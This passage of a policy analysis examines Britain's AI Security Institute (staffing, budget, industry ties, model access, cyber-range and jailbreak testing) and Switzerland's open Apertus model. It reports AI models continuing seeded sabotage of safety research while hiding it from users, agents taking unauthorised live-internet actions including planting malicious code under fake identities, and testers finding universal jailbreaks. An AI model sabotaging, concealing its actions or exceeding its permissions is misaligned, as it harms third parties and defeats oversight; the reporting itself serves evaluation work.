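This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because a few very large share awards can raise an average, and staff costs normally include payroll taxes, which the AISI salaries leave out. DeepMind's cost per employee in 2020 is a more cautious benchmark, though it predates the surge in demand for AI researchers that followed ChatGPT. An AISI researcher at the salary ceiling earns less than a third of even that figure. The Star reports that many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there.

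Shares account for much of the difference in pay, and a government department has none to offer. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by mid-2026 investors were discussing a valuation of $900 billion. Each share gained less than that 225-fold increase because the company issued many new ones, but an early employee with a modest grant could still have become very rich. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, had backed Anthropic early. After joining AISI, he sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest, a decision he has called expensive but right.

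Most people could live on £145,000 in London without difficulty, so the main thing researchers give up by joining AISI is the chance to become rich. That is easier for a 25-year-old, or for someone who has already made money at a lab, than for a mid-career researcher with children and a mortgage. The pay scale may therefore leave AISI short of the experienced engineers who run large projects, although AISI publishes no breakdown of staff by experience.

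The institute could afford to pay its most valuable researchers more than the £145,000 ceiling. If all of the roughly 100 technical staff earned that maximum, they would cost £14.5 million a year, about a fifth of the budget. Paying the 20 most valuable £500,000 each would add £7.1 million. Paying everyone OpenAI's average would cost £230 million a year, far beyond the budget. The obstacle to higher pay for a few is more likely political, since ministers would have to defend paying researchers far more than the prime minister.

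### The budget, and the comparison with CAISI

AISI received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint, an Indian business newspaper. At that rate, the money would last just over three and a half years. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It is unclear how many years this covers, but if spread over three, it would raise the budget to about £106 million a year.

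The Star's figure of £360 million for the institute's total funding predates the October announcement, so it isn't the sum of these two amounts. It presumably includes £120 million that the taskforce and institute received before the 2025 settlement. If so, total funding since 2023 is now about £480 million.

Published estimates put AISI's budget at about six or about eight times CAISI's, depending mainly on how they treat CAISI's loan. At The Star's exchange rate, £66 million is about $88 million, which is 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million with the loan and 8.8 times its $10 million without it. Spreading the £240 million evenly over four years gives £60 million, or $80 million, a year, which is exactly eight times CAISI's budget without the loan. The October money will widen the gap unless Congress increases CAISI's funding. At £106 million a year, AISI's budget would be more than nine times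 CAISI's, even counting the loan.

Headcount is harder to compare. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, strategy and operations teams, which the Star's figure of "roughly 100 employees" probably leaves out. There is no reliable public total for CAISI, but if each employee cost $250,000 in pay and overheads, its $15 million budget would support 60 people and leave nothing for computing. The two governments agreed in 2025 to exchange staff, which would give the Americans some use of Britain's larger team.

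AISI gets some of its compute from outside its £66 million budget, through priority access to national computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion that other researchers also use. CAISI can draw on other agencies' specialists for classified tests, so both bodies have resources that their budgets don't include.

### Who joins, and why

Irving is the best-documented recruit. He left DeepMind in December 2023 and officially started at the institute in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argued that coordination between AI developers and governments is important and that too few people work on it. At the time, he thought he was setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy, because most of the safety work he wanted to do seemed to fit better inside a company.

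Two years later, in *Reflections on AISI*, Irving called this "a bad take". He now thought that the companies' safety teams work on a fairly narrow range of ideas, partly because of groupthink, and that there is much more room for independent research than he had realised. He also found that officials gave the institute more freedom as it produced results. He wrote this while recruiting a successor, but he was also admitting a mistake.

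AISI also has access to the reasoning traces of models from several labs, meaning the step-by-step working that a model writes before it answers. A researcher at OpenAI can study OpenAI's traces in depth, but no single company can let its researchers compare traces across rival labs as AISI does. AISI also promises freedom from product pressure and opportunities to publish.

Access to models is therefore part of what AISI offers recruits. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the institute lost the chance to test the model and may also have become less attractive to recruits. If companies kept refusing access, AISI would have to attract people with its mission and salary alone.

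Other employers can offer a mission too. The Indian Express's *'We need more time'* (2026) reports that Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI because he was worried about the dangers of AI. He joined METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models. His choice supports the idea that some very employable people care more about safety than money. It also shows that AISI competes for them with organisations that have no civil service rules to work around.

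The staff who accepted AISI's salaries are weak evidence about the people who did not, and nobody has published how many candidates turned the institute down or how long its hardest-to-fill vacancies stay open. The only safe conclusion is that the terms were good enough to recruit about 100 people in three years, including several who could have earned far more elsewhere.

### How long they stay and where they go

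No official turnover figures or audits of AISI's staffing appear to be public, so the evidence comes from individual careers.

| Person | Role at AISI | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver Ilott | Founding director | Interim director general for AI at the science department |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist | Founding a non-profit for research on AI alignment in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Vice-chair of AISI and part-time fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution |
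| Peter Wallich | Senior adviser on AI risk | The Constellation Institute, an American AI safety non-profit |
| Antony Declercq | Head of institutional strategy | RAND Europe, a policy research institute |

The source for Declercq's move is RAND's profile, *Antony Declercq*. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* mentions another person who helped set up the institute and is now founding an AI company in San Francisco.

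None of the five people in the table went to a frontier lab, which counts against the view that AISI trains people for the labs. But senior people and policy specialists are easy to trace because they write about their moves, while the labs have most reason to recruit engineers in their twenties, and it would be surprising if none of those engineers had gone.

Staff told The Star that their time at AISI was a "tour of duty", the phrase Michael Kratsios used about the people he wanted for CAISI. Short stays suit a testing body fairly well, because someone fresh from a lab knows how the newest models work and that knowledge soon goes out of date. The drawback is that the institute keeps losing its leaders. Irving left after about two years, for family reasons. Leung stepped back from her full-time roles at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet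 Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor and former research director, has also left.

In October, the AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Current openings* page advertised for research directors. By the end of November the institute had two new directors, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). AISI has changed its director twice and lost several of its best-known technical leaders in a little over a year. Irving still advises it and Leung is its vice-chair, so it has kept some of their knowledge. But companies deal with AISI voluntarily, and some of their trust probably rests on personal relationships that a new director has to rebuild.

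### Ties to industry

Critics of British AI policy worry more about staff moving between government and companies than about staff leaving. Their main example is Matt Clifford, who helped build the Frontier AI Taskforce and advised the prime minister on AI. In 2026 he took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and at first planned to remain chair of ARIA. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, told ministers that this was a clear conflict of interest. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by excluding him from particular decisions.

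Clifford then resigned from ARIA. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* points out that nobody has alleged that he did anything improper. But openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's sovereign AI* argues that the damage comes from the contacts and knowledge of government that Anthropic has acquired. It notes that Sunak, who created AISI, also works with the company.

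Neither man was testing models at AISI when he joined Anthropic, so these cases are more relevant to access to ministers than to the institute's findings. Researchers who come from a lab may still own shares in it worth many years of government salary, which could impair their judgement as testers. Hogarth sold his shares, but it is not clear whether AISI requires its researchers to do the same. Researchers who hope to join a lab later may also hesitate to embarrass it. City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll* discusses similar moves elsewhere in British technology policy and says their combined effect on decisions is very hard to measure.

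The institute's results show little sign of leniency. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's. But it shares much of its research only with companies and certain government agencies, so outsiders cannot tell whether it played down anything important.

The White House's removal of Collin Burns from CAISI suggests that refusing to hire anyone with industry experience would be a worse mistake. AISI could instead publish rules on shareholdings and ask testers to wait a few months before joining a company whose models they have examined. It could pay them while they wait, which would cost £72,500 for six months at the top salary. Any such rule would make the institute slightly less attractive to join.

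### What AISI can do with these people

AISI's £66 million is about a fifteenth of the £1 billion a year that Blair and Hague used as a benchmark. The October money would probably raise that only to about a tenth. This is enough for testing, where a small, skilled team can find flaws that a company with thousands of employees has missed. AISI can match the labs at testing, and it has the advantage of seeing several companies' models.

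AISI can compete on some problems in safety research. Its staff run experiments on open-weight models, look inside them for signs of hidden aims and review companies' safety arguments. Irving thinks some work still goes more smoothly inside a company, such as research that needs large-scale training or full access to the inner workings of the strongest models. AISI's researchers also do not receive information about how companies train their top models, according to The Star, and higher salaries would not change that.

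AISI adapts existing models for its experiments but does not try to build its own general-purpose model. Its success in hiring is therefore weak evidence that Britain could staff a laboratory that did. Such a laboratory would need many more engineers and would have to keep them together for years. It might also appeal less to the people who accept AISI's salaries. Some of them joined because they think safety research is not keeping up with the technology, and they might not take a pay cut to help a government speed the technology up.

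## What influence Britain's AI Security Institute has had

AISI has hired people who understand frontier models, but that does not mean companies listen to them. Its influence on companies could take four forms, each harder to achieve than the last:

1. A company gives the institute access to a model.
2. The institute finds a weakness that the company had missed.
3. The company fixes the weakness.
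4. The company delays, restricts or cancels a release because of what the institute found.

AISI managed the first three in 2026. There is no known case of the fourth.

### How AISI gets access

No British law requires developers to show AISI their models. Companies do so under voluntary agreements and can decide for each release what to share and when. AISI tells job applicants that it has "priority access to top models", and it recently signed another research agreement with Google DeepMind.

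In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, versions that the public could not use, and internal security information, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The testers also worked with early safeguards, so they could report weaknesses while Anthropic still had time to fix them. Anthropic said their findings had informed changes to its defences.

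OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes the access OpenAI gave AISI. GPT-5.6 works alongside a second AI system that checks its answers and blocks dangerous ones. AISI could read this monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy it applied, and could see in real time how the safeguards classified each attempt to get past them. Real attackers see none of this. Four private testing firms could also read the monitor's reasoning, so being a government body was not the only reason AISI got that access.

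AISI's access to models is sometimes incomplete or too brief. It could read GPT-5.6's full reasoning but not that of the older models it used for comparison, so it could not be sure how much the model's behaviour had changed. Anthropic shared early versions of Mythos 5 so AISI could measure the model's hacking skills, but AISI had so little time to test the final safeguards on the public version, Fable 5, that it had not finished when Fable 5 came out.

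### The 32-step network attack

AISI measures hacking ability partly on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. An attacker must complete 32 linked steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI estimates that this would take a skilled person about 20 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The range had no defenders, and setting off alarms had no consequences, so the test could not show whether the model would succeed against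 a well-protected company.

The result probably did not change what Anthropic did. The company had already decided to restrict the model when it announced it on 7 April, six days before AISI published its findings. AISI may have shared some results privately earlier, but nothing public suggests that they prompted the decision. Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing its own product as extraordinarily powerful, so the test was more useful to outsiders, who gained a reason to believe the claim.

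AISI has since built harder ranges, and models have kept catching up with them:

| Range | What it simulates | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A weakly defended company network | Mythos 5 finished it in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts; Mythos 5 did not finish it |
| Doing Life | A company network with basic defences | No model had finished it by June 2026; the best reached step 21 of 23 |
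| Zero Energy | A well-defended company network with no deliberate way in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra finished it in every completed run; GPT-5.6 never did |

The Mythos 5 and Doing Life results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the Cooling Tower success comes from The Decoder.

AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The models still had to find their own route through the defences, which The Last Ones did not require.

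AISI had expected the Zero Energy cyber test to last for months. Its director, Henry de Zoete, said the models passed the first time the institute tested them, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, but it did not attribute those safeguards to AISI's findings.

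### Fable 5 and its safeguards

AISI tested how easily an attacker could get round the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with hacking. Within a few hours, its testers found a technique that made the model answer individual hacking questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but not to complete a long one reliably.

Most of Anthropic's other outside testers got less far. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts to break similar safeguards on an older model, and only two succeeded, each on a single task. In a private competition on Fable 5 itself, none of 2,000 submissions worked. Another partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks against the final safeguards and got no harmful answers. Trajectory Labs, a private testing firm, had partial successes on the older model, including one working attack on a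 browser flaw.

AISI had therefore found a weakness that most testers had missed, though it warned that the time this took was not a fair measure of the safeguards' strength. It is unclear whether Anthropic fixed the weakness. Anthropic published the finding, said that AISI was still testing, and promised to keep improving the safeguards with AISI's help. Anthropic released the model on 9 June.

Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. AISI had not found a universal jailbreak, so the launch was consistent with the company's own standard. But AISI had made substantial progress in less time, and a more cautious company might have given it another week.

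Three days later, the US government forced Fable 5 off the market over a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. Evidence of a weakness could evidently stop a release, but only when it reached a government willing to use its legal power over Anthropic.

### GPT-5.6 and repeated testing

AISI had a clearer effect on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July. The two organisations worked in rounds. AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed its safeguards, and AISI attacked them again.

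In every round before the launch, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, apparently without making it less capable. OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (about 80 chips running for a year) on automated searches for such jailbreaks, and the four private firms had been testing for over a month.

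OpenAI said that before launch it worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported. This is the best evidence that AISI makes a company's product safer. Xander Davies, whose team did this work, told The New York Times, in a profile carried by The Star, that companies "actually strengthen their system with us".

The fixes made attacks harder but did not rule out new ones. AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, and it had also found a universal jailbreak in the previous model, GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

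OpenAI knew this when it launched GPT-5.6. It argued that serious harm requires a long chain of successful steps, and that other measures, such as banning suspicious accounts, would interrupt the chain even if one safeguard failed. This argument is reasonable, but OpenAI decided whether it was good enough. AISI could point out the remaining risk but had no say in whether to accept it.

AISI also tested how the model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. It found no confirmed case of GPT-5.6 spontaneously sabotaging AI safety research. When AISI placed the model in the middle of a task where sabotage had already begun, it actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of cases. In 76% of those, it mentioned the sabotage in its reasoning but not in what it told the user. AISI also found that monitors were much better at catching this behaviour when they could read the model's reasoning than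 when they saw only its actions. That finding is useful to companies deciding how to supervise their models, but OpenAI did not say whether it changed anything as a result.

### An accident during testing

Testing can cause harm. In July 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI had run the test 122 times, and in ten of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 took the other two.

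In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented fake identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it. Ticong reports that a human rejected the code and that investigators found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking safeguards, so the test did not reflect ordinary use.

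The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account. It then began building tighter network controls and a system to detect and block such behaviour as it happens, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It should have had both before it connected the agents to the internet, but OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar mistakes. Both had disclosed within the previous month that their models had hacked real organisations or websites during tests.

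In response to the accident, Anthropic acknowledged failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour, paused some outside hacking tests and tightened its containment. In Anthropic's later simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI probably deserves little direct credit for that improvement, because Anthropic had not yet finished reviewing the institute's records.

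### Has AISI ever changed a release?

Anthropic writes in its system card that outside evaluators' findings contribute to its decisions about launching a model. AISI could therefore have influenced a release without the public knowing. If a company postponed a launch by a week, neither it nor AISI, which relies on companies' trust, would have much reason to disclose the delay.

Public evidence suggests that AISI has little influence over when companies release their models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 before AISI had finished testing it, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 even though AISI expected to find more jailbreaks. The Trump administration caused the only known delay to GPT-5.6. Companies decide when to sell a product, but AISI can change its safeguards, which matters a good deal to the people they protect.

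### The comparison with CAISI

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 has four sections on AISI's tests, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 has three. Neither has a section on CAISI, the American centre, but that doesn't necessarily mean CAISI found nothing.

Anthropic said the US government had also tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch (Quartz, 2026). A few months earlier, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 had included separate sections on CAISI's and AISI's hacking tests. CAISI's results disappeared from the cards around when the White House told it to stop publishing its assessments.

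AISI's results are still more useful to outsiders than CAISI's. Banks and foreign governments can act on its published tests, and researchers can check how it reached its conclusions. AISI also has more influence within the British government than CAISI has within the US government.

### Influence on the British government

AISI's closest partner is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps organisations defend against hackers. The NCSC helped AISI design its harder ranges and reviewed the security of Zero Energy.

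The NCSC issued advice based on AISI's Zero Energy results the day AISI published them. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, take unnecessary systems off the internet and deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. He pointed out in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that none of this advice was new and only the urgency had changed. Many organisations will ignore it, as they ignored earlier versions, but AISI's work now reaches them through an agency they already know.

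AISI also has direct access to the prime minister. Jade Leung advised Keir Starmer on AI while she was the institute's chief technology officer. TRT Haber reports that Andy Burnham received the Zero Energy findings before he said on 30 November that it was time to draw a clear line to keep humans in control of AI. The findings may have influenced his statement, or he may have planned to make it anyway.

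In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, planned to warn that the labs could not be left to regulate themselves and to tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) also mentions warnings to ministers from the heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, so AISI was only one of several bodies pressing for action. Britain has still not given AISI the power to demand a model or delay a release.

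### Influence on other governments

Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed institutes similar to AISI, according to The Star. The clearest link is with Australia. Leung met government leaders there in 2025, and the country opened its own AI security centre in 2026. Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney, who helped organise the visit, said AISI had become a template for others. Chatham House's *The UK can cement its place in the global AI race* (2025) called AISI "the gold standard of governance institutes worldwide".

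It is hard to tell how much these countries copied Britain and how much they responded to the same events. The US announced an institute in the same month as Britain, and by then ChatGPT had alarmed many governments. Founding an institute is also much easier than getting the access Britain's has. Most of the new institutes are in countries whose governments have no special power over American labs, so they will need testers good enough for the companies to want their help.

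The profile in The Star also reported that the Trump administration was considering AI vetting rules with some similarities to the British approach. But the order Trump signed in June relied on security agencies and classified benchmarks, whereas the British institute is civilian and publishes many of its results.

### When Washington stopped the tests

AISI's dependence on goodwill became obvious in September 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 and the White House asked for American tests to come first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it.

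An American official gave the reason, "Because they're American companies", and said that the US wanted to secure its own systems first. A country can reasonably want to protect its own systems before it tells others how powerful a new hacking tool is. But if the American tests last until launch day, AISI misses the period when a company can most easily fix the problems AISI finds.

The White House reversed its decision within weeks. Butcher, citing The Telegraph, reports that by 11 October it had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after Narayan lobbied privately. OpenAI's statement that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its November launch suggests that access did return. The reversal helps AISI, but also shows that the White House can decide whether Britain tests models from a company with a main site in London.

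Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory (The Next Web). Britain could require tests of any model sold there, but companies might then launch later in Britain or not at all, and the US could forbid them to hand over a model. A law might also make access less useful. OpenAI showed AISI its monitor's reasoning because it wanted help finding weaknesses, while a company forced to cooperate might hand over only what the law listed.

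The EU's AI Office can demand information and fine companies, but European officials still waited longer than AISI for access to Mythos. Britain would probably do best with a legal minimum, such as a right to test models before they launch in Britain, and voluntary cooperation beyond that. It would need to be willing to enforce the minimum against American companies while depending on the US government for access.

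AISI can study open-weight models without anyone's permission because it can download them. It found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If American companies cut off its access again, AISI could still tell ministers what any criminal with enough computers would soon be able to do. It could not warn ministers about the newest models or help companies fix those models before launch.

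### The AI Biosecurity Lab and the companies' credits

In October 2026 the government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, a second public body that will depend on AI companies. It will receive £100 million of public money and use AI to detect and track biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for their models, according to Eastern Eye, while Google DeepMind and the life sciences company Basecamp Research will contribute expertise.

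The credits are worth up to twice the laboratory's public funding and about three times AISI's annual budget. They could pay for a great deal of useful work, such as a biologist using a frontier model to search thousands of genetic sequences for signs of a new pathogen. The laboratory could not train a comparable model itself.

But the laboratory can spend the credits only on the issuing company's services, not on salaries, equipment or a rival's model. The public announcements do not specify how long the credits last or what happens if a company raises its prices. If the laboratory designs its methods around Claude and GPT, it may have to pay full price for them when the credits run out. Another American export order could suddenly make the credits unusable.

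Credits alone would not be enough for the laboratory's biologists, because Fable 5 passes many biology requests to an older model and GPT-5.6 blocks some work that could help someone make a weapon. The companies that make these models both have programmes that give approved researchers wider access. The government should secure that access in writing, since £200 million of credits would be much less useful if the models did not answer the laboratory's most important questions.

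The risk to independence depends on the laboratory's work. If it only tracks diseases, gifts from AI companies create little conflict, much as a hospital can accept discounted computers. But its remit includes risks that could arise from more powerful AI systems. If it has to judge whether Claude or GPT makes biological attacks easier, two of the companies it judges will be supplying most of its resources, measured by face value. Outsiders would then have reason to wonder whether its scientists were holding anything back, even if they never did.

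AISI already depends on the same companies for access, so it is not completely independent either, but it can stop using a model without losing two-thirds of its resources. The government could reduce the problem by publishing the terms of the credits, fixing them for several years whatever the laboratory finds, and leaving judgements about the donors' models to AISI. It could also pay for enough computing to run open-weight models, so that the laboratory could continue if a company withdrew. On those terms the credits would add capacity. Otherwise, they would mostly give the government temporary free use of the companies' services.

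### Skill, nationality or the labs' own interest

Labs give AISI access because it serves their own interests. A company wants to find a jailbreak before criminals do, and customers are more likely to believe a government tester than the company's own staff. OpenAI gave private firms similar access to its safeguards, which suggests that it mainly wanted capable testers, whether or not they worked for a state. Companies may also hope that voluntary testing will make governments less eager to pass laws.

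AI companies keep inviting AISI because of its technical skill. It found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had done its own extensive search, and it got further with Fable 5 than almost anyone else. Germany's cybersecurity agency also represents a friendly government with a large economy, but it had no direct access to Mythos Preview, so those traits alone don't explain AISI's invitations.

Being British has helped AISI less, and has sometimes hurt it. Links with GCHQ give AISI expertise and credibility that a private firm would struggle to match, and a minister could lobby the White House on its behalf. But AISI needed that lobbying only because it was foreign, as American testers kept their access to Mythos 5.1. Britain's alliance with the US had not protected it in June either.

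The labs' commercial interests also limit what AISI can achieve. A company benefits when testers find a flaw it can fix before launch, but it can lose a great deal of money if it follows advice to delay a product for three months, and nothing currently requires it to do so.

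## Laboratories that governments fund but do not run

AISI's researchers work for the government and test models that companies have built. A government can also pay universities or companies to do AI research and leave the hiring and the science to them. The researchers are then not bound by civil service pay bands, and ministers find it harder to redirect their work. But the expertise stays with the university or company, so the government has to find a way to use it. Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and Britain have each tried a version of this.

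### Apertus, the Swiss model

Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, released the AI model Apertus in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). Anyone can download the trained model, as with other open-weight models, but the team also published the training data, the code and intermediate versions.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments). The text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English.

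The larger model trained on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Alps, a public supercomputer with 10,752 of them. The main run took about 6 million GPU-hours, not counting failures and downtime. The team estimates that it could repeat the run in about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or nearly 9 million GPU-hours including overheads. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the computing would cost between $12 million and $18 million. Anthropic spent that much on computing every six to nine hours in the first half of 2026.

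The team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. It built the new versions by training its existing models further, on roughly 4 trillion more tokens for the small one and 2 trillion for the large one (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). At the speed of the original run, the large model's extra training would have taken about 800,000 GPU-hours. The new versions accept images and sound, can reason before they answer, and handle documents four times as long as before.

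### Learning to train a large model

The Swiss team learned much of what it did from technical failures. Early runs slowed unpredictably because the storage system could not keep up. A fault in Nvidia's driver flooded some processors with interruptions, and a bug in the Linux operating system crashed whole machines until the engineers patched it. They also had to stop system software from taking memory that the model needed. After these repairs the run was steady, and at 4,096 chips it kept about 80% of its small-scale efficiency.

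Few public researchers in Europe have this experience. In the American Genesis-Science-1 project, Arcee's staff will gain most of it. In Switzerland, university researchers and the supercomputing centre's engineers gained it. They published what they did, so other public teams can avoid the same faults.

Keeping such people together is harder. The first technical report lists 17 people in its core team, and only eight of them appear among the core team or contributors of the second report, a year later. Some turnover is normal in a university because doctoral students graduate. All three project leaders stayed, and the core team grew to 23. But the project has to keep training newcomers, and a frontier lab can hire the people who leave.

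### How good Apertus is

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared Apertus only with other open models. The table gives some of their results, in percentages, for the models' chat versions.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.6 | 88.2 | 94.8 | 88.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
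| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 30.6 | 35.0 | 59.6 | 46.9 |
| Regional knowledge in 44 languages (INCLUDE) | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |

Llama comes from Meta and Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba. Neither company publishes its training data, and both models were several months old when Apertus appeared. OLMo is a better comparison because its developer, the American non-profit Ai2, also releases everything. OLMo was less than half the size of Apertus and still did better on four of these five tests, so openness explains only part of the gap. The Swiss team had not yet used reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, which most of its rivals had used to improve their models' mathematics and coding.

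Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company, estimated that the first version of Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it came out, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026). Artificialy builds products on Apertus, so it has no obvious reason to understate the model's performance.

Version 1.5 is clearly better. The large model's average on tests of reasoning, mathematics and code, measured before the final stages of training, rose from 42.6% to 58.3%. It still trails the strongest open-weight models on most measures. The Zurich digital agency Liip compared it with a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, in a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city. On one measure of answer quality, Liip's *Apertus 1.5* reports 59% for the Swiss model and 87% for Luna. The gap had narrowed only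 from 30 points in Liip's earlier comparison to 27, because competing models also improved a great deal that year.

Apertus does best on work that large companies have little reason to prioritise. Xu and colleagues asked bilingual people to rate translations without knowing which model had produced them. On translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, the small Apertus 1.5 scored 77 out of 100. EuroLLM, a European model nearly three times its size, scored 3.5, and a small model from Mistral scored zero. Some of the raters had helped write the report or knew someone who had, but a difference of more than 70 points is too large to be explained by that.

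### Who uses Apertus

The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate administrative documents, mainly for its migration office, which handles personal files in several languages and does not want to send them to a foreign company. A news site in Basel runs the model on its own machines to search years of parliamentary transcripts, according to CSCS (2026). AI Singapore adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages, partly because it could see exactly what the training data contained.

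By September 2026 people had downloaded Apertus more than 4 million times, but the project knew of only about 70 outside deployments. The deployment figure is more informative, because one person can download a model many times or never use it. Liip had not used Apertus in any client project, and Ibrahim quotes early users who called it "unusable". Artificialy prefers it for many translation jobs but finds it weaker than other open-weight models at multi-step tasks.

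A US export order cannot switch off a copy that runs in Ticino, and the project's leaders now give this as a reason to continue. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reports that Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders, told a Zurich conference in October 2026 that access to international AI was not guaranteed. The article's main example is the June shutdown of Anthropic's models. Version 2.0 is already training on thousands of chips and should appear in 2027. Schlag says it will be the largest model the team can train on its own infrastructure.

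The independence is only partial. The chips and much of the training software come from Nvidia. The team also wrote a charter of 11 principles for the model's behaviour, drawing on Swiss values such as neutrality and consensus, and found in a small survey that Swiss residents overwhelmingly agreed with them. To train the first version on controversial topics, the team used Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to score answers from 1 to 9 for how well they followed the charter. This was practical, and anyone can inspect the method, but it meant the model relied on foreign AI to learn Swiss values.

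### Research that companies have less reason to do

The Swiss team also wanted to show that a developer could train a large model while respecting copyright and privacy. Many websites use a file to ask AI companies not to collect their text. The team removed the text of sites that had opted out by January 2025, including copies that others had collected before the sites opted out. It also filtered out personal details.

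To stop Apertus from reciting its training data, the team used the Goldfish objective. A model normally learns to predict every token in a passage. With this method, a fixed rule determines from the preceding 50 tokens whether the model is trained to predict the next one. The rule leaves out the same tokens each time the passage appears, so the model should never learn the passage in full.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested this by planting passages from old books in the training data, some of them 128 times. Apertus generally reproduced these no better than passages that were not in its training data. The method failed for texts such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, because the web contains many copies with slightly different line breaks. These differences move the gaps, so the model can learn from one copy what is missing in another. This happened with 22 of more than 10,000 test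 passages.

European regulators can use results like these. A company that tells them it cannot avoid memorising copyrighted text now has to explain why a university consortium largely avoided it. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore points out that giving up some data also reduces performance, so companies have a partial answer. But the evidence gives regulators modest influence over private developers that they would not have if Switzerland had downloaded someone else's model.

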